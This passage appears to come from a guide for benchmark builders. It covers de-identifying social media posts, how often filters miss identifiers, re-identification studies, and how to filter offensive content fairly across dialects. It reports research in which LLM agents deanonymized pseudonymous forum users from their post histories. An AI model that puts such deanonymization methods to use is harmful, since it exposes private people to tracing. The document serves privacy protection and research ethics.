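The team starts by dropping the account fields. Oh and colleagues treat this as part of the GDPR's duty to keep no more data than the research needs, so the team can't keep a field just because it might prove useful later. The team can move the Post ID to its separate secure file and keep only the year from the timestamp. Oh and colleagues say that removing usernames and IDs offers "minimal protection", and here the full text of the post remains.

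Next, a program replaces account mentions and web links with placeholder tokens such as USER and LINK. If a post mentions two accounts, the program can number them so that the story still makes sense. It should restart the numbering with each post, or the tokens will connect one post to another. This step removes the vet's link, but the sentence before it still points readers to the local paper.

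Email addresses and phone numbers follow standard formats, so the program can search for those patterns. *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of test data for such filters, reports that pattern rules covered emails, phone numbers and dates that trained name taggers missed entirely. The program replaces the phone number in the vet's post with PHONE, but it misses the email address because she spelled it out in words, as people often do to avoid spam. In *REDACT* (2026), another test of these filters, Microsoft's free tool Presidio found only 7% of identifiers that a writer had disguised and 2% of those given in part.

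Names have no fixed format, so the team needs a tagger, a model trained to mark words that name people, places and so on. In a simple example from OpenAI, its tagger, Privacy Filter, turns a man's name, street address and phone number into three tokens. A tagger should find "Tomasz" in the vet's post, but it may mistake the dog's name, "Biscuit Tin", for a person's or miss it.

The team can replace each name with a token, as the Reddit dataset GoEmotions does, or with a different name. A substitute name gives a chatbot more natural text and helps conceal any real name that the tagger missed, because readers can't tell which names are real. But a chatbot may answer differently if the new name suggests another sex or ethnic origin, so the substitute should match the original in those respects.

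The team then makes places, dates and ages less precise. Ellerwick becomes "a small town", 12 April becomes "a few weeks later", and 34 becomes "30s". The team keeps the £6,000 because the size of the loan affects which advice is best. It should also keep the order of events and the rough time between them, since a quarrel a week after a loan differs from one ten years later.

After these five steps, the post reads:

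> I (30s, F) am the only vet in a small town. My brother NAME borrowed £6,000 from me in the spring and lost it on a greyhound called Biscuit Tin. USER told me last time to ask for it back, so I did, at Mum's 70th a few weeks later, and he threw her cake in the harbour. The local paper reported it (LINK). Now he wants to move in. If you've been through this, text me on PHONE or write to hness at example dot org. Am I wrong to say no?

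A person has to do the rest. The reviewer deletes the request for messages, the sentence about the newspaper, the dog's name and the writer's job:

> I (30s, F) live in a small town. My brother NAME borrowed £6,000 from me in the spring and lost it on a greyhound. USER told me last time to ask for it back, so I did, at Mum's 70th a few weeks later, and he threw her cake in the harbour. Now he wants to move in. Am I wrong to say no?

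Reviewing all 5,000 posts at two minutes each would take about 167 hours. The edited post is much safer than the original, and the label still fits. But most of its sentences are still the vet's own, so a search could find her original post if it is online. Anyone who was at the party would recognise the story without searching.

### How much a filter leaves behind

A filter is measured by its recall, the share of the identifiers in the text that it removes, and its precision, the share of its removals that really were identifiers. If a post contains ten identifiers and the filter removes twelve passages, eight of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Low recall exposes people and low precision damages the text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a new tagger with a recall of 68–72% on legal and medical text, points out that a missed identifier is often worse than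 an unnecessary removal.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured that tagger on 32 sets of test data. Recall varied widely with the kind of text. Suppose the 5,000 advice posts contain three identifiers each, or 15,000 in total. This is what the filter would do to them at four of the rates that Uppala found:

| Kind of text tested | Recall | Precision | Identifiers left | Harmless passages removed |
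|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text made for training such filters | 84.9% | 86.2% | 2,265 | about 2,040 |
| Medical text with invented identifiers | 81.8% | 32.4% | 2,730 | about 25,600 |
| Financial documents | 49.0% | 63.8% | 7,650 | about 4,170 |
| General text, people's names only | 28.1% | 67.7% | 10,785 | about 2,010 |

The medical text is probably the closest to an advice forum. At the filter's recall on that text, about 45% of the posts would still contain at least one identifier if the misses fell at random. The true share would be lower because misses tend to cluster in oddly written posts. Human reviewers who caught four in five of the remaining 2,730 identifiers would still miss 546. If misses fell at random, the filter alone would need a recall of about 99.7% to leave identifiers in no more than 50 posts.

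These figures are only a guide. Uppala counted a match only if the tagger marked the exact characters, so some of the "misses" would still have removed most of a name. But none of the tests used social media posts, which contain more slang, nicknames and misspellings. The tagger did best on emails and phone numbers and worst on people's names. It failed almost completely on names in Persian and Ukrainian text, so a builder can't assume that a filter tested in English will protect people who write in other languages.

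Recall also gives every identifier the same weight, even though some reveal more than others. A filter that removes "she" and "married" but leaves a date of birth has a recall of two thirds, yet the person may still be easy to identify. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive identifiers, while the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%.

Krčo and colleagues measured whether people remained identifiable after 12 tools had processed invented transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. They asked a language model to guess the details that each tool had tried to hide. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered any direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

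| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of the tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Krčo and colleagues chose people with rare combinations of details, so the percentages are better for comparing tools than for predicting how many Reddit users a filter would leave exposed. Azure protected stated details best, but often by deleting harmless words. GPT-4.1 left more of the text intact, which matters for a benchmark. Most tools gave little protection when a text only implied the details. Advice posts often imply them, for example through a remark about a night shift or a school run instead of a stated job or age.

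### Tracing quoted posts

Even before language models made searching easier, researchers had shown that a post's wording could identify the person who wrote it. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) examined 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that analysed tweets, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quotations, the team found at least one quoted account holder in 68 of the 81 papers (84%). Of the 112 papers, 23 printed a username, which made searching unnecessary. Only one paper reported that its authors had obtained consent to disclose identifying information.

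Researchers still quote social media posts word for word, despite warnings against it. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a 2024 review of health research, found that 52 of 76 studies containing users' posts quoted them verbatim.

Rewording a post helps hide its source only if the changes are substantial. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tried to find the Reddit posts used in 22 research reports. He located sources for all three reports that quoted posts exactly and for 11 of the 19 in which researchers claimed to have reworded them. In one of those 11, the researchers had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and in another they had changed little more than the punctuation. Others had replaced names and places but kept the writer's unusual words. The researchers whose sources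 he could not find had rephrased thoroughly, drawn on many forums or tested their rewording before publication.

A benchmark exposes far more text than these papers did, because it publishes thousands of whole posts. It also usually names the forum, which narrows the search. But Ayers et al. and Reagle counted a paper as traceable if they found even one of its sources, so their percentages are not the chance of tracing any particular post. They also traced posts only as far as the account, which may reveal nothing more if it is a throwaway with one post but can reveal a great deal if it has ten years of comments.

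### Single posts and whole histories

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their posting history without being given their names. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the direct identifiers from a summary of each user's activity, and an agent with web access then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%). About 90% of the names it gave were right, and it declined to name anyone in most of the other 112 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

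The researchers warn that these people were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, because they had openly linked their accounts to their real names and so had little reason to be careful about what else they posted. The result shows that removing direct identifiers is inadequate for people like them, but it does not show that two-thirds of all Reddit users could be identified.

A test on Reddit produced a far lower figure. Lermen and colleagues took users who had posted in a large film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts, and tried to match them. At 99% precision, they correctly matched only 2.8% of users. However, they had reduced each user's posts to opinions about films. When they used people's wider comment histories, split into earlier and later parts a year apart, they matched about a third of users at the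 same precision.

In both Reddit tests, the researchers linked one set of posts to another and did not find real names. The results may also overstate the danger, because two halves of one account are more alike than a person's main and secret accounts. Still, the film test shows that each further detail makes a person easier to find. At 90% precision, the researchers matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

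This strongly favours benchmarks with a single post per author, though one text can be enough to identify someone if it is long and specific. Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify 33 scientists from single interviews about their work, and judged that they had identified nine. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish what they work on. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports verified identities for 53 people (about 4%) in a broader set of 1,250 interviews from the same source. At the same rate, 5,000 advice posts would expose about 210 people. The true number could be higher or lower, since most posts are shorter than an interview but say more about the writer's private life.

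Even a single post can expose its author's whole posting history if its exact words lead a reader to the account. Limiting the number of posts per author therefore works best when the builder also changes the wording or restricts who can read the posts.

### One identifier for 17 years of posts

The hardest case is a dataset that hides usernames but keeps each person's posts together. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab et al., 2026) presents more than 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 about race, sexuality, age, disability, weight and skin tone. The corpus replaces each username with a random identifier that stays the same across all of that user's posts and all six subjects. The released records also include each post's text, forum, time and Reddit Post ID, and an estimate of the US state or world region where the user lives.

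Researchers have good scientific reasons to keep a persistent identifier for each user. Without one, they cannot tell whether a forum became more hostile because its members changed their minds or because new members arrived, or whether 500 posts came from 500 people or from one. Post IDs let other researchers reconstruct conversations and check the data against its source.

But the identifier also links what a person has said about their sexuality, disability and weight over up to 17 years. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that these linked posts are much more revealing together than any one of them is alone. The Post IDs also lead back to the original posts, so the random identifier provides very little protection against anyone determined to undo it.

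Hemmatian and colleagues write that they "do not claim that re-identification is technically prevented". Instead, they withhold the list that connects usernames to identifiers, and they require users to register and accept an agreement that forbids re-identification and limits the data to non-commercial academic research. They also withhold the posts they used to train their location model, because people could trace those posts to accounts. People could also trace the posts in the main corpus, but the training posts are more sensitive in one respect because they were chosen for statements about where the writer lives.

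An agreement deters honest researchers from misusing the data, because they have careers to lose. It offers much less protection against a stalker who registers under a false name, or after a copy leaks. The ethics board at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln decided that the project was not research on human participants, partly because the team would remove user-level identifiers before any analysis. That reason is weak when the released data contain Post IDs.

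Unlike ISAAC, which is a research corpus, a benchmark can usually do without a persistent identifier for each author. Builders need to know which posts share an author when they split the data into training and test sets, because otherwise a system may score well by recognising someone's style. They can split the data privately and then delete the identifiers. If later users need to follow people over time, the builder could give each person a new identifier every year or for every subject, and leave out the Post IDs. This would shorten each person's linked posting history, but someone could still search for the text of a post.

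### Stronger measures and their cost

Most benchmarks lose almost nothing by taking only one post from each author. It is easy to find 5,000 different authors on Reddit, and the scores will no longer depend on a few prolific ones. However, a test about people instead of posts, such as one that estimates personality from everything a person has written, needs long histories, so its builder should keep it on a server or behind gated access.

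Paraphrasing makes a post harder to find by searching. In *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information*, a study of how businesses discuss privacy law on Reddit and Stack Exchange, Kyi, Santos and colleagues (2025) paraphrased every quotation and sometimes changed details of the situation. *Response to the Netflix Docuseries "Big Vape"*, a 2025 study of YouTube comments, describes a useful further check. The researchers searched Google for their altered quotations to make sure that nobody could trace them.

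Paraphrasing posts to hide who wrote them can conflict with the duty to give credit. Kyi and colleagues left out the attribution that Stack Exchange prefers, because a link to the author would have identified them. The open licence on Stack Exchange posts solves the copyright problem for a benchmark builder who republishes them, but it requires credit, which makes it harder to hide who wrote the posts.

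A paper may contain twenty quotations, but the advice benchmark has 5,000 posts. Paraphrasing them by hand would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. It could also ruin benchmarks that test irony, dialect or hate speech, because the system has to understand the exact wording and a paraphrase may remove the difficulty. Advice posts can be reworded more freely because the label depends mainly on what happened. But changing a £6,000 loan to £60, or a brother to a flatmate, could change the best advice, so annotators should label the rewritten version, not the original.

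Language models can do the rewriting much faster. Li and colleagues tested a system called AURA on the 53 interviews that they had already shown to be traceable. AURA finds the details that might give someone away, writes several possible replacements and chooses the version that reveals least. The researchers then had three AI models try to identify the speakers again:

| Treatment | Speakers still identified, out of 53 |
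|---|---|
| Standard removal of names and other identifiers (Presidio) | 26–40 |
| An earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 |
| AURA | 0–7 |

This is the best evidence so far that rewriting protects people better than deleting names. But the versions of AURA that provided this protection kept only 72–76% of the useful information. Li and colleagues measured this by checking whether facts about the speaker's background and opinions could still be recovered together. Losing about a quarter of the information may be acceptable in a study of general attitudes, but in an advice post, the lost information could include the fact that decides who was in the wrong.

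Rewriting also depends on knowing what to hide. Krčo and colleagues tested an anonymiser that rewrites a text repeatedly until another model can no longer infer the listed details. Among people whose details were plainly stated, 2% remained identifiable when the list was complete, compared with 56% when the anonymiser used the standard list from Presidio. Real posts don't come with a complete list, so the benchmark team can't expect the lower figure.

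Using a commercial model to remove identifying content sends the unfiltered posts to another company. AURA worked about as well with models that a university can run on its own computers, which avoids this problem. The team should also avoid rewriting a test with one of the chatbots it will compare on that test, because a model may handle text in its own style more easily.

Some methods instead use differential privacy, replacing words at random under a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal. At the setting Krčo and colleagues chose for their main comparison, one such tool left 88% of people whose details were explicitly stated identifiable. Stronger settings hide more but can make a long text incoherent.

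The most thorough option is to discard the post and write a new story about the same kind of conflict. The new story contains none of the original wording to search for, and copyright does not protect the bare facts. But it may be a poorer test. Bagdon and colleagues found posts written for a study easier to classify than genuine ones, and chatbots may similarly do better on invented quarrels than on real ones, which are messier.

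Evidence from medicine suggests that lighter changes can do less damage. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a Swedish medical model performed almost identically after its developers replaced the identifiers in its training data. Another study it cites found that performance losses varied across five medical tasks and that people were still at risk of re-identification. Results from medical records may not carry over to a test of judgement, where names and small details can affect the answer.

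The advice team can measure how rewriting affects its benchmark by privately running the same chatbots on the original and rewritten posts, then comparing the scores and ranking. If the chatbots approve of bad behaviour in 42% of the originals but only 30% of the rewritten posts, rewriting has made the test easier. The team should then keep the originals on a server for scoring and publish the rewritten posts only as examples. If the scores and ranking barely change, the team has a good case for releasing the rewritten version and keeping the originals private.

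## Removing or keeping offensive content

A post that identifies nobody can still be offensive. In the advice benchmark, one writer might swear about her landlord, another might repeat a slur his uncle used, and a third might ask about a sexual problem. If the team deleted all posts like these, the benchmark would no longer test how chatbots respond to anger, prejudice or questions about sex, which are common on advice forums.

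### Four kinds of offensive content

Vulgar posts contain swearing or crude language, and a builder should normally keep them. People swear when they are angry or upset, so a filter for swearing also removes a lot of ordinary feeling and opinion. Pastor and Oostdijk labelled tweets about vaccines and immigration from a collection built without a profanity filter. In one tweet, the writer swears about a vaccine mandate while making the kind of argument the dataset is meant to capture.

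Hateful posts attack or demean people for a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, often without swearing. Whether to keep them depends on what the benchmark measures. The builder also has to decide what counts as hateful, because there is no standard definition. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviews 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language in 36 languages. For 71 of them, the builders borrowed an earlier definition; for 41, they wrote their own; and for 23, they gave none.

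Sexually explicit posts range from pornographic spam to questions about contraception. The advice team should delete the spam and keep the questions, because people ask chatbots such questions too. It should still leave out posts that expose a recognisable partner's sex life, and any sexual post by or about a child.

Builders have the least choice about illegal content, but what is illegal varies by country. German law bans distributing text that incites hatred against ethnic or religious groups, with some exemptions for research and teaching. US law protects most hate speech but not genuine threats. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess almost everywhere, and in Canada the ban extends to some written material. Even a text-only benchmark can contain links to such images. The team should agree a reporting procedure with its university's lawyers before collecting anything, and nobody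 should open, copy or forward a suspect link.

### Reasons for removal

How a team should handle offensive posts depends on whom it wants to protect. A warning and the freedom to skip posts may be enough to protect readers and annotators from distress. These measures do not help the people a post attacks, because republishing abuse gives it a new audience and keeps it available after the platform has removed it. Deleting a victim's name protects that person, but restricting access to the dataset does more for others in the targeted group. If the law prohibits a post, a warning is no defence, and the team has to delete the post or find an exemption that covers its work.

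Developers also remove offensive text so that models do not learn to produce it. This is a good reason to filter training data but a weak one to filter a test set, unless the benchmark includes training posts or a crawler might collect the file for training. Filtering can also remove text by and about minorities, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) argues that models trained without such text will perform poorly for those groups.

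### How filters work and where they fail

A word-list filter discards every post that contains a listed word. It is easy to apply and inspect, but it ignores meaning. Dodge and colleagues studied the list used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it included the word "sex". In a sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. A word-list filter also misses any insult that uses only ordinary words.

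A trained classifier gives each post a score, and the builder discards posts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts but also removes more harmless ones. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024 and found that they balanced these errors very differently. On a set of long online comments, Google's general text service flagged 58% of the harmless ones and missed only 2% of the toxic ones. On a set of partly machine-written statements that mostly avoided slurs, Jigsaw's Perspective API flagged 1% of the harmless statements and missed 75% of the hateful ones.

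Excluding whole forums or websites spares the builder from judging each post. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) filters adult content using a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools normally use to control internet access. The list also covers sites where users may post adult material, including several social networks, so this method can discard a lot of harmless writing. It also misses abuse on unlisted sites.

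Human reviewers can consider context, but they are slow and often disagree. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics, judged texts from C4. They largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but hardly agreed on whether a language model should be allowed to produce it. They agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a text reinforced stereotypes.

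### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 10,000 posts, half in Standard American English and half in African American English. In each half, 500 posts are hateful and 4,500 are harmless. The builder removes every post that a classifier scores above 0.5. In this example, which uses invented rates, the classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts in both dialects, but its false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags) is 4% for Standard American English and 12% for African American English.

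| | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 180 | 540 |
| Hateful posts left | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts left | 4,320 | 3,960 |

The filter removes three times as many harmless posts in African American English as in other dialects. A builder would miss this difference by checking only how much hate the filter catches, which is the same across dialects, or only its overall false-positive rate, which is 8%.

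Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make the filter fairer. Suppose that raising it to 0.8 lowers the false-positive rates to 2% and 7%, but the classifier then catches only 60% of the hateful posts. It now removes 90 harmless posts in one dialect and 315 in the other, so the ratio between the dialects has grown from 3 to 3.5, and 200 more hateful posts stay in the dataset.

A better solution is to keep the lower threshold and have people read everything the classifier flags. Reading the 1,520 flagged posts at 30 seconds each would take about 13 hours. The reviewers should know both dialects, and they should also read a random sample of the unflagged posts to estimate how much hate the classifier missed.

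### Whose posts do filters remove?

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that several widely used datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on them reproduced the association. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), such models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Some of the bias came from the annotators, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

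Two years later, Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4's word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to build datasets from web pages.

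More recent tests suggest that classifiers still have this problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15 respectively, and the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the highest and lowest.

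Both results have weaknesses. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless and tested a single older model. The estimates for web pages and tweets, including Dodge and colleagues', all rely on software to identify the dialect. When Deas and colleagues' annotators checked pages that the software had confidently labelled African American English, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the filters may have been rejecting junk, so the true gap between dialects could be smaller than it appears.

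Tests from 2026 avoid this problem by using sentences that people have labelled. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table gives the results for four of the systems in two of the languages. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are recent language models built to screen messages.

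| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

Newer models clearly improve on word lists in English, but a builder can't assume that they work as well in other languages. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary posts. The two newer models are meant to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems.

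*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. It tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the relevant communities. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Across all the posts, no system agreed closely with the community's judgement, and nearly all did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Another system became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory uses when a sentence was added to its instructions saying that reclaimed language was acceptable.

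Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas a moderation tool normally has only the text. The general-purpose models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also much weaker than the best available by late 2026. A builder who wants to use a newer model should test it on a few hundred posts from the actual forum, labelled by people who know the community, and report both kinds of error for each dialect.

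The choice of filter also affects whether others can repeat the work. Chance and Chang note that Perspective API, which many researchers have used to score posts, is now deprecated. Benchmark builders should therefore save each post's score, the threshold and the classifier version.

### GoEmotions as a case of selective filtering

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) made separate decisions about different kinds of offensive content in *GoEmotions*, a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They started from comments posted between 2005 and January 2019, chose forums with at least 10,000 comments, and discarded deleted and non-English comments.

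They then excluded forums marked as unsuitable for work and forums where at least 10% of comments contained offensive, adult or vulgar words. From the remaining forums, they removed every comment containing a word on their offensive and adult list. They also read the comments that mentioned an identity and removed those they judged offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability.

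GoEmotions kept comments with milder swearing, on the grounds that they are central to learning about negative emotions. The finished dataset supports this choice, since for anger and annoyance, the five words most strongly associated with each include swear words.

Other steps made the sample more balanced. The team kept comments of 3 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and limited the number of comments of the most common lengths. It trained a trial model on 2,200 labelled comments and used it to estimate the emotions in the rest. It then dropped forums where more than 30% of comments were neutral, or where fewer than 20% were positive, negative or ambiguous. It also reduced the share of common emotions and popular forums. The team drew a random sample for labelling from the remaining 315,000 comments, which came from 482 forums.

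Finally, the team masked people's names and religious terms with the tokens NAME and RELIGION. The annotators saw the original words, so a label may depend on a word that later users can't see. Masking religion makes it harder for a model to learn to associate a particular faith with anger, but it prevents anyone from using the dataset to test whether a model already makes that association.

The advice team could copy the distinction between swearing and more serious abuse, but it should not delete every post that contains a slur. If a man asks whether to exclude his uncle from a family party for using a slur, the slur is the reason for the quarrel. The team can replace the word with a token such as RACIAL SLUR and keep the post, as long as its annotators label the masked version. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists may be incomplete and that their judgements of what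 was offensive may be biased. They released the lists with the dataset, so others can check what the filter removed.

### When the benchmark is about hate speech

A benchmark for detecting hate speech has to contain hate speech. Masking the slurs would change the task, and removing the worst posts would make the benchmark a poor test of whether a system can find them.

How a builder searches for hateful posts can distort the test as much as filtering. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of the datasets they reviewed used keyword searches to find posts. These searches mostly find hate that uses the chosen words, so a system may score well by recognising those words. Seven datasets used scores from existing models to find posts, which can favour systems that make similar mistakes. A good benchmark also needs hateful posts without slurs and harmless posts with them. HateCheck, a public test suite,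 does this with pairs of sentences, such as one that uses "queer" as an insult and one that reads "We fought hard for queer rights."

Releasing all the posts lets other teams repeat the test, find mistakes in the labels and see which groups the benchmark underrepresents. Hate speech labels especially need this scrutiny because people disagree about them. Defenders of full release can also point out that the abuse was already public, and that anyone who wants to insult a minority can find examples without a research dataset.

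A labelled collection of offensive posts is more useful to an abuser than scattered ones, because it can help them train a model to write abuse or find wording that escapes detection. If it is released, the people targeted also have no say in whether the abuse circulates again. Gated access reduces these risks, but it may exclude people without a university position, including members of the targeted groups. Withholding the dataset prevents misuse most reliably, but then nobody else can check the labels, and other teams can use the benchmark only if the builder offers a hosted test.

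Few builders discuss these choices in print. Wang and colleagues found 11 papers that considered misuse, and these typically concluded that the benefits of the research outweighed the possible harm. The review cites four teams that kept their datasets private because of such concerns and three that restricted how others could use theirs. Only 14 papers disclosed that an ethics board had approved or exempted the research, and another 27 discussed ethical issues without mentioning a review. The other teams may have had approval without reporting it.

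Gated access is the best default for real hateful posts, because it gives other researchers the text, and the arguments for full release mostly do not depend on anyone else having it. Full release is easier to justify for sentences that experts invented, as in much of HateCheck, because they expose no real author or victim. Withholding the text makes sense when the abuse cannot be separated from details that identify its target.

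### Annotators, warnings and printed examples

Annotators may have to read hundreds of abusive posts, whereas most readers see only a few examples. Hartmann and colleagues note that many commercial content moderators, who do similar work, have severe mental health problems and that some earn as little as $1.80 an hour. Yet only nine of the papers in Wang and colleagues' review discuss the wellbeing of annotators, participants or researchers. Some of the nine teams let annotators leave at any time, while others provided mental health support, briefings or regular check-ins.

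Annotators have little real freedom to leave if they lose their pay by doing so. A team should show them typical examples before they agree to take part, let them skip posts without a penalty, limit how long they work each day and pay them for breaks. Members of a targeted group are often the best judges of reclaimed slurs and coded insults, but they are also the people the posts attack, so they should be able to choose which kinds of abuse they read.

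A content warning should come before the examples and describe what they contain. Wang and colleagues name the section with hateful examples in their warning, so readers can avoid it. A dataset's web page needs a warning too, because many hosting sites automatically display the first few rows. The builder should also turn that preview off.

Researchers differ on whether to print slurs in papers. Hartmann and colleagues reproduce offensive terms in full for transparency, Sabadin and colleagues mask the racial slur in their examples, and Chance and Chang refer to slurs by their initials. Masking is usually enough because readers can still recognise the word. Anyone who needs the exact text can consult the dataset. Some researchers avoid quoting hateful posts, and an invented sentence can usually make the same point.

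## What the NLP community asks of dataset builders

Researchers also set rules for one another. The ACL can reject a dataset builder's paper from its conferences, which publish much of the field's work, but it cannot impose fines. Most of its rules on data require builders to explain what they did rather than follow a set method.

### From voluntary documentation to a checklist

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are short descriptions of a language dataset that cover why the builder chose the texts, which variety of a language they are in, who wrote and labelled them, and in what setting. Users of the dataset can then judge whose language a system has been tested on and where the system might fail.

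Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for datasheets in the same year, borrowing the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet can describe any kind of data, and it covers everything from why the dataset was made to how it will be maintained. Its questions include whether people consented and whether they can withdraw that consent.

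Builders could ignore both formats without consequences. *‘Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?’* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021) discussed the legal and ethical principles for collecting and sharing text, and proposed a standard checklist that all NLP conferences could use to review data use. NAACL, the ACL's North American chapter, combined this proposal with a NeurIPS checklist and one on reproducibility, according to its *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the peer-review system that ACL conferences share, adopted the combined checklist in December 2021. The checklist was meant "to inform and educate", according to ARR's *Arr Changes December* (2021).

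### What the ACL requires

The ACL takes its general principles from the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under this code, ACM members must avoid harm, respect privacy, and use computing resources only with authorisation or when the public good compels it. Public accessibility alone does not count as authorisation, so the fact that anyone can read a page does not by itself entitle researchers to scrape it. But researchers could still defend scraping that a platform forbids if the public benefit is strong enough.

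The *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024, last amended September 2025) has more specific rules. It lists ignoring a dataset's licence as a breach of scientific integrity, along with inventing results and doing research on human subjects without ethics board oversight where a board is available. Before submitting a paper, researchers must obtain any permission they need to disclose material. They must release any data they have promised by the time the paper is published.

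The Responsible NLP checklist turns these principles into questions that researchers answer when they submit a paper. Six of the questions in ACL Rolling Review's current version matter most for public posts:

| Question | What builders should explain |
|---|---|
| B2: licences and terms | The licence of each dataset, the source's copyright and terms, and the legal basis for using data without consent |
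| B3: intended use | Whether they used existing data as its makers intended, and whether the purpose of the new dataset fits the conditions of access |
| B4: identifying or offensive content | How they looked for it, what they removed, and what harm could follow if a search still finds the people concerned |
| B5: documentation | The languages, subjects and groups of people that the data covers |
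| D3: consent | Whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use |
| D4: ethics review | Whether an ethics board approved the data collection or exempted it |

B4 does not require builders to delete everything offensive. ARR accepts that swearing occurs naturally in text and that hate speech may be the subject of the research.

B3 is more restrictive, because it means that if builders obtained data for research, nobody should use anything derived from it outside research. This is a problem for the advice team, which wants chatbot companies to use its benchmark. If Reddit grants access only for non-commercial research, the team needs Reddit's permission for companies to test their chatbots on the benchmark, whatever licence the team puts on its own labels.

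The questions on consent and ethics review are easy to miss because they come under a heading about annotators and human participants. A team that scraped posts and used forum votes as labels might answer "no" to the heading and skip both questions. But the consent question, D3, covers everyone whose data a team uses, including people who don't know about the project.

### What a missing or false answer leads to

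An honest "no" on the checklist is not a reason for rejection. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) accepts, for example, the explanation that the researchers could not find a dataset's licence. Since December 2024, however, a badly completed checklist can lead to desk rejection, where the organisers turn a paper down without a full review. According to ARR, common faults are answering "yes" to every question, even irrelevant ones, and omitting explanations or section numbers. In its current call for papers, ARR extends the penalty to "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

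Reviewers can refer a paper to the Ethics Advisory Committee, and ACL Rolling Review (ARR) can reject it on ethical grounds alone. ARR's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* gives an invented example in which researchers get an account by deceiving a site's moderators, copy private posts and release them with usernames. In the model review, the reviewer cites the code's rules on authorisation and privacy, and asks the researchers to document any permission they had and explain how they will remove personal details before release.

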